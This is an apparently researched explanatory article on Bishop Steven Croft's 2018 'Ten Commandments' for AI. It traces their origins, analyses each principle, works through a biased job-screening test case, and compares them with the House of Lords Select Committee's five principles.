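# Bishop Steven Croft's "Ten Commandments" for Artificial Intelligence (2018)

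## How a bishop came to write principles for AI, 2017 to January 2018

The ten principles are ethical rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, presented at a policy seminar in London on 27 February 2018. They ask, among other things, that AI benefit everyone, respect privacy, reduce inequality and never have autonomous power to destroy. Croft and the press called them the "Ten Commandments of AI", and headlines such as Christian Today's *Bishop issues 10 commandments of artificial intelligence* established the name. People still remember the list partly because of this nickname and partly because Croft belonged to a House of Lords committee that was finishing a long inquiry into AI. Seven weeks after the seminar, the committee published five principles that closely match half of his ten.

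### A seat on the Select Committee

Croft sat in Parliament because he was a bishop. Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, because theirs is the established church, with a legal tie to the state. Five senior bishops have seats automatically. According to Church in Parliament's *Lords Spiritual*, most of the other 21 seats go to the longest-serving bishops of English dioceses. Croft joined this way in 2013, while still Bishop of Sheffield. Bishops in the Lords belong to no party and can do whatever other members do, including committee work. The Electoral Reform Society's *Why are there Bishops in the House of Lords?* objects that 26 Anglicans cannot represent even the range of Christian opinion, let alone Muslims, Jews or humanists.

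A select committee is a small group of members who take evidence on a subject and publish a report, to which the government normally replies. Most House of Commons select committees shadow a government department, while the Lords organises its committees by subject. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the Lords also sets up special committees that investigate one current issue and finish within about a year. These special committees can recommend but not legislate, and they dissolve after reporting.

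The House of Lords created its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Select Committee) on 29 June 2017 to study what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. Its 13 members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, and Lord Levene, who chaired the UK business of the defence manufacturer General Dynamics. The Select Committee's final report, *AI in the UK* (2018), records that they received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. They also visited the AI company DeepMind in London and researchers in Cambridge, and a data science firm taught them how to program a neural network, the brain-inspired kind of software behind much of the recent progress in AI. One of the five questions that guided the inquiry was what ethical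 issues the development and use of AI presented.

Croft wanted to join the Select Committee so that there would be "a voice of the Church" in a debate about what it means to be human, as he explained in late July 2017 in Church Times' *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017). He also hoped to raise four practical matters: the future of work, control over personal data, the use of AI to target and persuade voters, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. At that point, the committee had only just called for evidence and had not yet heard a witness. All four matters appear in the ten principles seven months later, so a good part of Croft's agenda predated the inquiry.

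Croft had some familiarity with AI. He was treasurer of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal body of interested members from both Houses, and his eldest son had co-founded a group of computer games companies. He later told his diocesan synod, in an address published by the Diocese of Oxford, that he had been invited to join the inquiry in early 2017, some months before the formal appointment.

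### August 2017: from the vacuum cleaner to superintelligence

Croft (2017) first set out the agenda at length in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short guide to the main issues posted on the Diocese of Oxford blog on 25 August. It opens with Croft's visit to Artie, a robot actor at Oxford Brookes University that performs scenes from *Star Wars* and *Jaws*, and then works through a series of topics, starting with a robot vacuum cleaner Croft had read about in *The Times*. The machine uses its cameras to map a living room and find the best route round it, then sends the map to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can sell the map to online shops, which can then email the owner about lamps or cushion covers that would suit the furniture, all without a person looking at any of it. Croft's main concern was personal boundaries rather than the advertising. He held that these boundaries are part of how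 people know who they are, and that people are "far more than consumers". He therefore argued that data protection law had to keep up, above all for the young and the vulnerable.

Croft turned next to work. The government had just announced trials of automated lorry convoys, and he thought the whole transport industry might change within a decade. He expected the professions to be affected too. He described, with apparent approval, DoNotPay, a chatbot (a program that holds a conversation) that had helped 160,000 people challenge parking fines without a lawyer. Its young developer had since extended it to help homeless people and refugees. Croft argued in this text that work was changing and that society must face the fact. He did not yet argue that AI ought to leave human work in place.

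The passage on politics is the weakest. Croft wrote that AI had shaped the outcome of the last two US presidential elections, because the side with the better social media campaign had won both times. His evidence was a popular book on machine learning and a television documentary. Those wins do not show that targeting decided either election, and he offered no evidence to separate its effect from other causes. He also cited a letter to the *Observer* from six peers, led by his fellow committee member Puttnam, against Rupert Murdoch's proposed takeover of the broadcaster Sky. They argued that the takeover would give a single company personal data on more than 13 million households, which it could use for political advertising. This concern about concentrated power holds whether or not micro-targeted advertisements swing elections.

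On weapons, Croft pointed to automated sentry guns already in South Korea and to an open letter, only days old, in which 116 founders and leaders of robotics companies asked the United Nations to prevent an arms race. He called technology "a neutral thing" with great power for good or ill, and asked what the British government's position would be. He turned to superintelligence only after discussing weapons. He distinguished "narrow" AI, which is good at one task such as the board game Go, from general AI, which could do most intellectual work that people can do. He recommended *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether humanity could control a machine far cleverer than itself.

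Croft later said the inquiry had changed his mind about which of these dangers mattered. Croft (2018), in *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, recalled that books and talks about conscious machines had kept him awake at first, but that evidence about the present later worried him more. In November 2018, in the speech reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate on impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), he told the Lords that his stock image of AI had changed from the Terminator robot to the supermarket loyalty card. The August post fits this account only loosely, because four of its five topics are already about the present, and its example of a vacuum cleaner that sells floor plans is similar to the loyalty card. But he did stop discussing superintelligence during the inquiry, and it is absent from his January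 2018 article.

Some of the pressure in that direction was visible at the first hearing, on 10 October 2017. The witnesses were Bostrom and two professors of computer science, Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Wooldridge told the members that general AI had made no substantial progress and was not in sight. The Select Committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records that Croft used his turn to ask about ethics. He asked whether the state should regulate AI, now or within a decade, or whether a voluntary approach led by industry would be better. He also asked whether computer scientists learned any ethics at university, saying that the country was still living with a generation of bankers who had not.

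Hall reassured him that every degree accredited by the British Computer Society has to include ethics. Wooldridge admitted that Oxford's was not accredited, though he said most computer science students would get ethics training. He thought existing professional codes covered most of what was needed, opposed a general AI law, and was "not convinced" that AI needed ethical guidelines of its own. Bostrom also opposed a general AI law but thought it might not be too early to set out a vision of AI for the common good, one that would benefit all of humanity rather than a single corporation or nation.

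The first of the ten principles, that AI should be designed for all and benefit humanity, is very close to that answer, but I would not conclude from this that Bostrom was its source.

Croft had already used the phrase "common good" in August. It has a long history in Christian social thought, where it means that institutions and tools should help everyone flourish.

### December 2017: what the therapy chatbot left out

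On 30 December Croft gave *Thought for the Day*, the short religious talk on BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, *Today*. That morning's edition was about AI. *Prince Harry to be guest editor on Today programme* (Ruddick, 2017) had reported that the programme had some seven million listeners a week and that a robot modelled on the presenter Mishal Husain would conduct an interview. In Language Log's *News program presenter meets robot avatar*, a linguist complained that the robot kept repeating "What do you mean? Can you give an example?" at the wrong moments, and rated it below ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966.

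Croft's own example was the Woebot, a chatbot therapist that draws on cognitive behavioural therapy and asks young adults each day how they are feeling. He called this a good thing. He then borrowed a joke from the film character Crocodile Dundee, who wonders why anyone with friends would need a therapist. Croft's serious answer was that many people do not have enough friends. The chatbot therefore meets a real need, but that need is a sign of something wrong. He then turned to what it means to be human, the question he thought lay beneath all the others about AI.

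His answer has several steps, spread across the talk, the January article and the synod address. It begins with creation. Croft, whose doctoral thesis was on the identity of the individual in the Psalms, quoted Psalm 139, in which the speaker thanks God for having "knit me together in my mother's womb". Human beings did not make themselves, but God gave them a "wonderful power to create", so they act according to their nature when they build clever machines. This is why Croft could be so cheerful about the technology. But people who create are still creatures, and so have limits. In January he wrote that people need to understand both their limits and their potential.

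Croft's argument assumes that human worth does not depend on outperforming machines, though he did not say so explicitly. He told listeners that every advance in AI showed him how wonderful it is to be human. If human worth rested on being better than machines at certain tasks, each advance would diminish it slightly. For Croft, it rests on a relationship with God, and chatbots cannot compete for that place however well they talk. In the synod address he said that God makes and loves human beings, "fallible, finite and flawed" as they are, and that in Jesus God became one of them.

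The radio talk is less consistent on this point than the address. In the talk, Croft also said that AI was "as yet" no match for human intelligence, and listed conscience, reason, love, weeping and holding a child as things that people have or can do. Some of these are capacities, and a comparison of capacities can go out of date, as Croft conceded with "as yet". The argument from relationship does not go out of date in this way, but it will persuade only listeners who share the belief behind it, leaving others with little more than the list of capacities.

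Croft wrote in August that science had put hard questions to faith in the 19th century and for much of the 20th, that Christians had not always responded well, and that in the 21st century faith should put hard questions to science. His questions were about fair access, privacy, political persuasion, weapons and the limits of human endeavour. These are matters of use and purpose that laboratory results cannot settle, and he did not dispute any scientific finding. Secular critics were asking most of the same questions. Croft's theology gave him reasons to care about the answers, but he could not determine from it whether, for example, a statute or a voluntary code would protect privacy better.

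### January 2018: eight issues and a second list

Croft (2018) wrote *Tough questions for technology* for the *Church Times* of 19 January, as the Select Committee was starting to condense its evidence. He listed eight issues for public policy, two of them about public understanding. He wrote that the country needed a better debate about AI, and that social media and AI together were making political opinion more antagonistic and weakening trust in common sources of news. On work, he now cited some estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. He expected the worst effects in the poorest communities, those still adjusting to the loss of mining and manufacturing. He knew such communities from his old diocese of Sheffield. Later that year he described to the Lords the Dearne Valley, in that diocese, where warehouses and call centres had replaced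 the coal industry and where he expected AI to bring immense disruption.

The remaining issues were education, data, ethics, growth of the AI economy, and leadership. Croft wanted more science and computing in education, but without neglecting the humanities. He feared that the large companies would extend their lead unless others had fair and secure access to data. He wrote that ethics "needs to run through everything".

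He then listed five theological questions, though only the first two are really questions. They are what it means to be human and what it means to be both created and a creator. In the third, he repeats the point about ethics word for word and adds that the Church's task is to speak of truth, faithfulness, equality and respect for individuals. In the fourth, he warns that AI will probably widen inequality unless someone intervenes, and suggests universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, as one possible response. The fifth is about harm again, from misused data to weapons and the sexualisation of machines. Policy and theology overlap so much in these lists that they are hard to separate, which may help to explain how Croft could write principles five weeks later that mention neither God nor the Church.

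Most of those principles can be traced to the three texts. The vacuum cleaner leads to the principle on data rights and privacy. The worry about elections and angry public debate leads to the principle against using AI to subvert democracy, truth or courtesy, and the sentry guns lead to the one on the power to hurt or destroy. The January article contains close counterparts to the principles that AI should reduce inequality, that people have a right to education, and that nobody should develop AI apart from its ethical consequences.

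A few of the principles have no precedent in the three texts, which contain no call for transparency or for clear signs that tell people when they are dealing with AI. Transparency had come up in the hearings, where Wooldridge called it a big issue because DeepMind's Go program could not explain how it played. Criminal misuse is also missing from the texts. It too probably came from the inquiry, which spent a session on cyberattacks on 28 November with Croft present. The principle that AI should augment human labour rather than replace it goes further than anything he had written about jobs, and the call to direct research at humanity's most urgent problems seems to be new in February.

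The January article mentions universal basic income, the sexualisation of machines, the growth of the AI economy and the need for national leadership, but none of these concerns became a principle.

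## The ten principles of February 2018

Croft presented the list in London on Tuesday 27 February 2018, at a seminar run by Westminster eForum, a company that organises policy conferences. The seminar was mostly about industry. The government had announced £75 million for AI in its autumn budget and was preparing a deal with the sector. Heriot-Watt University's advance notice, *Artificial intelligence and robotics*, listed public trust, cybersecurity and "unanticipated threats" last among the topics for discussion.

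Both chairs were members of the Select Committee. According to the programme in Westminster eForum's *Artificial intelligence and robotics* (2018), Lord Clement-Jones chaired the first half and Croft the second, which began with a session on trust, regulation, ethics and cybersecurity. That session's speakers were Andrew Joint, a technology lawyer at Kemp Little; Matt Houlihan, who handled government affairs at the network company Cisco; and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. Croft also gave closing remarks, which fill about a page of the organiser's transcript.

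He probably read out the ten principles in those closing remarks, because the trade site Internet of Business reported the next day that he had set out his plan after chairing the debate. Currier (2018), in *Top priest shares ‘The Ten Commandments of A.I.’ for ethical computing*, reproduces the start of that report, which attributes the name "the Ten Commandments of AI" to Croft. Computer Weekly's *AI must develop for the greater good and cut government admin* attributed the commandments to "Lord Bishop, Peter van Gelder". Van Gelder, the director of Westminster eForum, spoke straight after Croft at the close, which may explain the mistake.

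Croft does not seem to have published the list himself. It is missing from the technology posts on his Diocese of Oxford blog, and the text survives in press reports. Christian Today and The Christian Post's *10 Commandments of Artificial Intelligence* both credit Internet of Business. Both also quote Croft on AI's power to shape debate or on personal privacy, but those remarks come from his blog post of August 2017, not from the seminar. In South Africa, Gateway News' *UK bishop issues 10 commandments for artificial intelligence* reprinted the Christian Post's version. ITPro's *UK gov is making a "massive strategic error" on AI funding* covered the same seminar without mentioning the list.

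### The principles in order

Croft came closest to writing a commentary on the ten principles in April 2018, when he explained the Select Committee's five principles on his blog. His remarks help to show what he meant by the ten where the two sets overlap.

**Principle 1** is that AI should be "designed for all, and benefit humanity". Croft did not say whom he was addressing, though only designers and the organisations that pay them could act on it. An AI system could meet one half of the principle without meeting the other. Driverless lorries, for example, might make goods cheaper for millions of people but put most lorry drivers out of work. The principle leaves open whether humanity benefits if the total gain is large, or only if everyone gains something. Croft did not settle this in April, when he wrote about who should make decisions about AI and argued that it was too important to leave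 to multinational companies acting for their shareholders, or to "a tiny group of innovators".

**Principle 2** calls for "transparency and fairness" and adds that AI should be "well signposted". Developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to carry it out. Signposting probably means telling people when they are dealing with a machine, since Croft's April commentary imagines a customer who cannot tell whether a call from the bank comes from a person. Transparency is less clear. It could mean that a company publishes its code, describes its data or gives reasons for each decision, and code is little help to a customer who wants reasons. Fairness could mean that an employer applies the same test to every applicant or aims for similar success rates among men and women, and these policies can produce different shortlists.

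**Principle 3** rules out using AI to "transgress the data rights and privacy of individuals, families, or communities". What it forbids depends on the rights people already have, so in practice applying it means consulting data protection law, which mainly protects individuals. The mention of families fits Croft's vacuum cleaner, which maps a whole household's living room, but he did not explain what privacy a community has. A lender might violate it, for example, if its software marks down everyone on a housing estate without exposing any resident's data. A harder case came up at the seminar, where Dame Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who had appeared before the Select Committee in October, wanted a legal and ethical framework that would open up confidential government data such as health records, partly because small companies lacked data to train on. Whether that would breach the principle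 depends on consent and safeguards, which Croft did not specify.

**Principle 4** is the most ambitious. Croft wanted the application of AI to "reduce inequality of wealth, health, and opportunity". Read literally, this rules out a spellchecker, which has no effect on inequality. He more likely meant the combined effect of AI on society, but no single company controls that, and the principle doesn't mention governments, which could influence it through taxes and benefits. Prayer Alert's *Ten AI commandments*, a summary for people who pray about the news, changed the wording so that AI should "not create inequality". A company can meet that version by leaving existing gaps as they are, whereas Croft wanted them to narrow.

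**Principle 5** covers "criminal intent" and the subversion of "the values of our democracy", truth and "courtesy in public discourse". The part about crime adds little, because fraud is illegal with or without AI. The rest goes well beyond the law, since rudeness and much lying are legal. It presumably applies to political campaigns, social media companies and foreign governments. Croft gave no test for subversion, which would be needed to decide cases such as a satirical fake video of a minister or a campaign that uses AI to send each voter a different but accurate message. He also did not say who would judge what is true.

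**Principle 6** is that AI's "primary" purpose should be to "enhance and augment, rather than replace, human labour and creativity". The word "primary" leaves room for some replacement, and in April Croft counted the delegation of routine jobs among AI's benefits. Software that lets one paralegal do the work of five augments that paralegal and replaces the other four. Joint gave a subtler example in Croft's own session. As a young lawyer he had read masses of case histories, a job that software can now do, but the reading was also how lawyers came to understand case law. A firm that automates this dull task may therefore leave its staff less able to do more interesting work.

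On the blog Tax Research UK, which endorsed the list on 5 March, one commenter disputed whether work deserves this protection and mocked the principle as the "Protestant work ethic". The blogger replied that most people want to work, for status, community and purpose as well as money.

**Principle 7** gives all citizens a right to be "adequately" educated to "flourish mentally, emotionally, and economically" in a world with AI. Croft does not say in the principle who must provide this education, but in his April commentary he assigns the duty to government and extends it to lifelong learning. The principle includes no measure of "adequately", and "citizens", if he meant it strictly, would exclude many migrants.

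Under **Principle 8**, nobody should develop or deploy AI "separately from consideration of the ethical consequences of its applications". This covers researchers as well as sellers; otherwise, a laboratory could leave the ethics to its customers. But the principle requires only consideration, so a company could comply by discussing the harm its product would do and then launching it unchanged.

**Principle 9** denies AI any "autonomous power to hurt or destroy". Croft clearly had weapons in mind; the list has nothing about keeping control of general AI. A sentry gun that fires without a human decision would breach the principle. Read literally, the principle would also rule out a ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and perhaps a driverless car, whose own choices can hurt people. Much depends on how "autonomous" is defined, so a government could accept the principle,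 keep its own definition and change nothing. Croft complained in April that British definitions of autonomous weapons were "out of step with the rest of the world".

Under **Principle 10**, governments should "ensure" that the best AI research and applications are directed towards "the most urgent problems facing humanity". Croft later wrote that it would be a tragedy if AI mainly brought better computer graphics and quicker takeaway pizza. Earlier in the seminar, Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation charity Nesta, had similarly complained that governments had no systematic programmes to apply AI to their most important challenges, such as schools and healthcare. Ministers can fix that with public money, but they have much less control over research inside private companies, so most governments could not ensure all that Croft asks. He also did not specify which problems are the most urgent.

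### What the biblical title adds

Four of the ten principles set out aims: benefit for all, transparency and fairness, less inequality, and support for human work. Another four forbid violating privacy, using AI for crime or to subvert democracy, ignoring ethical consequences, and giving AI autonomous destructive power. The other two give citizens a right to education and governments a duty concerning research.

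In the biblical Ten Commandments, or Decalogue (Exodus 20), God speaks in the first person, recalls that he brought the Israelites out of slavery in Egypt, and addresses each of them as "you". Most of the commandments are prohibitions; the exceptions are to keep the Sabbath and honour one's parents. None of Croft's ten mentions God or is a "you shall not" addressed to a person. Half of them have AI itself as the grammatical subject, and since software cannot take on a duty, the reader has to work out which person should.

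Croft's principles are further from the biblical commandments than an earlier bishop's version. In the mid-1970s Hugh Montefiore, then Bishop of Kingston-upon-Thames, presented a conservationist Decalogue that kept God's opening declaration and the old form of address, as in "You shall not steal the inheritance of posterity". The University of Bath's *Ten Alternative Commandments* (2021) reprints it, though the blogger found it "impossible to like". Croft also used religious language when writing for Christians. In July 2019 he adapted the Beatitudes, the blessings with which Jesus begins the Sermon on the Mount, for Christians who use social media. That text refers to being "made and loved by God" and consists largely of personal promises, such as not to boast online. His audience in February 2018 consisted of officials, academics and business people, whom he could not expect to share his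 beliefs.

The title made the list easy to remember and gave journalists a headline. It may also reflect Croft's view of ethics. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Bishop Steven Croft On Keeping Humanity at the Centre of New Technology* (2021), he doubted that morals could be "manufactured out of nothing". On that view, rules for a new technology have to draw on an older moral tradition, and the title refers to one. The principles themselves do not depend on that tradition, so an atheist could accept all ten.

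The title can also mislead. Commandments come from an authority that people must obey, but Croft was making proposals. Commandments also sound absolute, but four of the ten are aims that a society can meet to varying degrees. And because the subject was AI, some people thought the commandments were meant for the machines. The word "robot" appears in none of them, but Adeogun, in *Bishop gives 10 commandments for robots*, called them "modern commandments for robots". Croft had joined the Select Committee the month before he read the newspaper article on the vacuum cleaner, but the same Premier Christian News story traced his concern about AI to that article.

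21st Century Tech's *An Anglican Bishop in the UK Proclaims the 10 New Commandments* (2018) compared the list with the Three Laws of Robotics by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, as did readers of Tax Research UK. Asimov's laws instruct robots not to injure human beings or allow them to come to harm, to obey human orders, and to protect their own existence. Earlier laws take priority over later ones, so a robot must refuse an order to hurt someone. Croft's principles are for people and have no order of priority, which is a problem when two of them conflict.

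### A test case: software that screens job applicants

Croft's April commentary includes a good test of the list, in which a computer decides on a job application using a faulty data set that is biased against the applicant, who never finds out.

At the seminar, Hall summed up the problem of biased training data as "bias in, bias out". Suppose a retailer trains its software on ten years of its managers' hiring decisions, and the managers tended to pass over women with gaps in their careers. The software learns what distinguished the people they hired, so it gives such women low scores. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data does not fix this, because a career gap or membership of a women's sports club carries some of the same information.

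The system most clearly violates the principle on transparency and fairness, because it is unfair and nobody has told the applicants about it. It also violates the principle on inequality, because it widens a gap in opportunity, and it is hard to describe as designed for all. The retailer violates the principle on ethical consequences only if it never looked for bias. If its staff found the problem and carried on, they still complied, because the principle requires only that they consider the consequences.

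Other principles also conflict. To find out whether the software is biased, the retailer needs to know its applicants' sex, ethnicity and disabilities, but many people would rather not give an employer that information, so checking for fairness conflicts with protecting privacy. The principle on human labour favours keeping recruiters in charge, with the software as an aid. But the bias in this example came from human managers, and if better software could treat women more fairly than they did, the aim of reducing inequality would favour replacing the managers.

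A commenter on Tax Research UK, who wrote as someone from the banking industry, claimed that more black and Asian people started businesses after British banks replaced their managers with credit scoring in the 1980s. He said that more sophisticated algorithms later brought the prejudice back. He admitted that there were no statistics to support this, but the anecdote shows why a preference for human judgement does not always favour the people Croft wanted to protect.

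The remaining principles have little or no bearing on this case. The retailer had no criminal intent, and in Britain employment tribunals, not criminal courts, normally handle discrimination in hiring. A rejected applicant is worse off, but the principle on power to hurt or destroy is about force. The principles on education and urgent research do not help her either.

The list would also give her no remedy. It does not specify whether she may see the reasons for her rejection, ask a person to reconsider or claim compensation, or whether the retailer or the software company is at fault. Existing law was already more specific. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, lets people ask for human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The same commenter pointed this out within days of the list's publication. Tax Research UK (2026)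 republished the ten principles alongside a reader's rival list, which included a right to "human review and appeal" and a duty to tell people when AI affects decisions about their lives.

### Are the principles too vague to be useful?

Critics soon raised the same difficulty about ethical principles for AI in general. Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) summarises the case made by Brent Mittelstadt, a specialist in data ethics. Many sets of AI principles resemble those of medicine, but Mittelstadt argued that doctors have much more to make their principles work. They share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and regulators who can end a career. AI developers have little of this, and their employers' interests may differ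 from those of the people their products affect. Croft's list is open to this criticism because it names no body to hear complaints and no penalty for ignoring its principles.

The best reply is that Croft was stating aims for later rules. In January he had called for codes of good practice as well as statements of ethical intent, and in April he described the committee's principles as "a starting point" for the work of the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. He also wanted regulation, because he thought the first generation of developers were "mainly very ethical" but the next might not be. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020) records that two years later he was still asking for an agreed standard for assessing uses of AI. The minister, Baroness Barran, answered that the government's data ethics framework already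 contained principles and that officials were updating it.

This reply works better for some of the ten principles than for others. A legislator could turn "well signposted" into a duty to tell callers that they are talking to a machine, and diplomats could build a treaty on the principle about autonomous power once they had agreed on a definition. Both principles could be made specific enough to identify a breach. That is much harder for "benefit humanity", which a technology company and its critics could both endorse. The aim of reducing inequality falls somewhere between, because it could guide policy if a government chose a measure, a starting date and someone to track it.

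The Decalogue is also short and leaves a lot undefined, but detailed rules follow it in the next chapter of Exodus. Under one of them, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death goes free if the ox had never gored anyone before, but faces death himself if people had warned him and he failed to keep it penned in. Croft's list came with no such rules, and he looked to Parliament, the government and the new Centre to write them.

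## From ten principles to five: the Lords report of April 2018

The order to print the 2018 report is dated 13 March 2018, two weeks after Croft's seminar, and the Select Committee published it on 16 April. It ends with 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations, on subjects from visas for AI researchers to the sharing of hospital records. Lord Clement-Jones presented it to the Lords that November and sorted the recommendations into five threads (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). Four concerned Britain's strengths as a place to develop AI, diversity and inclusion, preparation for changes in work, and people's control over their own data. He called the fifth, an ethical approach to developing and using AI, the "unifying thread".

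The members wanted a growth fund for small AI companies, a review of the data that large technology companies hold, and a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on an ethical framework. They relied mainly on a voluntary code to deal with ethics, and they did not want a new regulator or a general AI law.

### What the AI Code was for

Many companies already had their own principles. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recorded that IBM announced three in January 2017 and the accounting software company Sage announced five that June. Kriti Sharma of Sage had taken her company's principles to 1,500 developers in London, but she told the committee that the effort would fail if each company worked alone. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to explain how his company ensured its staff followed its principles. As a technologist, he said, "it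 is not my core thinking". The government had done little better, publishing an ethical framework for public-sector data scientists in May 2016 and then neglecting it.

There was also a commercial reason for a code. Some public bodies were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable, especially after the controversy over the Royal Free hospital trust's deal with DeepMind. A common code would make this clear to both sides.

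The Select Committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to draw up the AI Code "with a degree of urgency", with help from the planned AI Council, an industry body, and from the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for AI. Public and private organisations could then sign up. The code would include checklists for people who design and use AI, worked examples, and separate versions for some sectors. An outside body, perhaps the Centre itself, would check that signatories kept to the code and could withdraw its "seal of approval" from any that did not. Parliament might later turn the code into law.

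### The two lists compared

The members offered their five principles as a starting point for the AI Code. The table condenses both lists.

| Croft's ten principles, 27 February | The five principles, 16 April | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Designed for all, and of benefit to humanity | 1. Developed for "the common good and benefit of humanity" | "Common good" replaces "for all" |
| 2. Transparency and fairness, and "well signposted" | 2. "Intelligibility and fairness" | "Intelligibility" replaces "transparency"; signposting goes |
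| 3. No use that would "transgress" the data rights and privacy of individuals, families or communities | 3. No use that would "diminish" the data rights or privacy of the same groups | "Diminish" replaces "transgress" |
| 4. Less inequality of wealth, health and opportunity | None | Returns in recommendations to government |
| 5. No criminal use, and no subversion of democracy, truth or courtesy | None | Returns partly in the word "deceive" |
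| 6. Human labour and creativity augmented, not replaced | None | Retraining takes its place |
| 7. A right to be "adequately" educated to flourish | 4. A right to education, to flourish alongside AI | "Adequately" goes |
| 8. No development or use without thought for the ethical consequences | None | Returns as a condition for research grants |
| 9. No autonomous power to "hurt or destroy" | 5. No autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" | "Deceive" and "human beings" are new |
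| 10. The best research directed to humanity's most urgent problems | None | Returns in Croft's commentary on the common good |

The change from transparency to intelligibility matters most. The members had heard that a system's source code does not show why it reached a particular decision, partly because the result also depends on the data. The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter warned them that telling "everybody everything" could be unhelpful, since people need information they can understand and criticise. The members preferred explanations suited to the person who needs them. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it chose a route, while an accident investigator needs far more detail about why it crashed. For some safety-critical uses, the members still thought regulators should be able to insist on full technical transparency, even if it made the system less accurate.

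The committee also said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delays some uses of deep neural networks. This condition would help the job applicant in Croft's example more than any of his ten principles, because the employer would have to explain its decision to her.

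Even so, the members did not all understand the principle the same way. The sociologist Giddens, in *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, took intelligibility to mean that users can easily understand the terms on which others will use their personal data. Intelligibility in this sense would improve consent forms, but it would not help the applicant find out why the software rejected her.

The 2018 report turned signposting into a recommendation and narrowed it. Under the recommendation, industry would set up a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI makes significant or sensitive decisions about them, which would not cover an ordinary chat with a machine. The report opens with an imagined day in which "you" ring the bank, talk to someone called Sarah, realise that she is software and do not much mind. But in his November speech, published by the Diocese of Oxford, Croft put signposting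 back under intelligibility and said that people need to know "always" when they are dealing with machines.

"Diminish" is stronger than "transgress", which implies breaking a rule. A company can diminish privacy lawfully, for example by burying consent in a long form. The education principle got weaker, at least in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), where citizens "should have" this right. In the 2018 report they "have" it.

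Adding "human beings" to the last principle solves a problem with Croft's wording, which would have ruled out a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles. It does not settle what "autonomous" means. The British government counted a military system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". A weapon that picks out targets by matching patterns has no such understanding, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it under this definition. The Select Committee asked for a new definition within eight months, closer to those used by other countries. It did not recommend a ban, although its own principle implies one. Lord Browne of Ladyton, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament (2022), recalled that the members had lacked the capacity to go further and thought the subject deserved a separate inquiry.

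### Where the other five principles went

The word "deceive" seems to cover much of the earlier principle on crime, democracy and truth. The Select Committee arranged its main recommendations under the five principles in an online summary. It put the misuse of research, cyber security and the distortion of public opinion under the principle on hurting, destroying and deceiving, but left out weapons. It wanted the government and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to commission urgent research on how AI might mislead the public. Croft likewise used this principle to defend "public truth and courtesy and freedom" in his commentary of 16 April.

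The committee's principle only partly matches Croft's, because it covers only *autonomous* power to deceive. If a campaign manager tells a program to write false stories about an opponent, the manager is doing the deceiving and the program is a tool. Croft's original principle clearly forbids this, but the committee's arguably does not.

The members called the risk of greater social and regional inequality "very real". They asked the government to explain how it would respond, and wanted the Social Mobility Commission to cover AI in its annual report. They were not yet convinced by basic income, which Croft had suggested in January, but they were watching Scotland's experiments. The committee's requests are clearer than Croft's principle because they give duties to named bodies. They are also more modest, since the committee wanted ministers to deal with any inequality that AI caused, while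 Croft wanted AI to reduce inequality in general.

The principle on human labour lost the most. IBM and Sage, which both gave evidence in person, had pledged that AI would augment human labour rather than replace it, and Croft may well have taken the idea from them. The committee reported these pledges but did not adopt them. It expected AI to enhance many jobs, remove many others and create new ones, and it proposed retraining, with industry matching the government's funding. Croft's principle would have required developers to consider whether to replace workers at all, while the committee's approach let them go ahead as the state and employers helped workers adapt.

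Croft's principle on ethical consequences required only that developers consider them. The Select Committee went further on research funding, and wanted universities and research councils to refuse money to AI researchers unless the researchers explained how others might misuse their work and how they would try to prevent it. This condition would not apply to a company that pays for its own research, although the AI Code would have asked signatories to consider setting up ethics boards.

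The call to direct research at urgent problems is the one least reflected in the recommendations. The committee encouraged the government to fund speculative AI projects on public policy problems and to advertise such problems on an online bulletin board. Croft treated the idea as part of the common good in his April commentary and again in November, when he asked for AI to serve "the great problems of the age".

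### Did the five come from the ten?

The two lists share too much wording for it to be a coincidence. Both use the phrase "individuals, families or communities" in a principle about data, and "mentally, emotionally and economically" in one about human flourishing. The five principles are also in the same order as their counterparts among the ten.

The dates fit as well. Croft wrote that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, broke the week after the committee agreed its report. The news came out on 17 March, which is consistent with the printing order of 13 March. UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Oxford* also gives 13 March as the end of his membership. The seminar therefore took place only about two weeks before the report was agreed, when a long draft must already have existed. The shared wording and dates cannot show whether the committee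 shortened Croft's list or Croft expanded a draft the members were already discussing.

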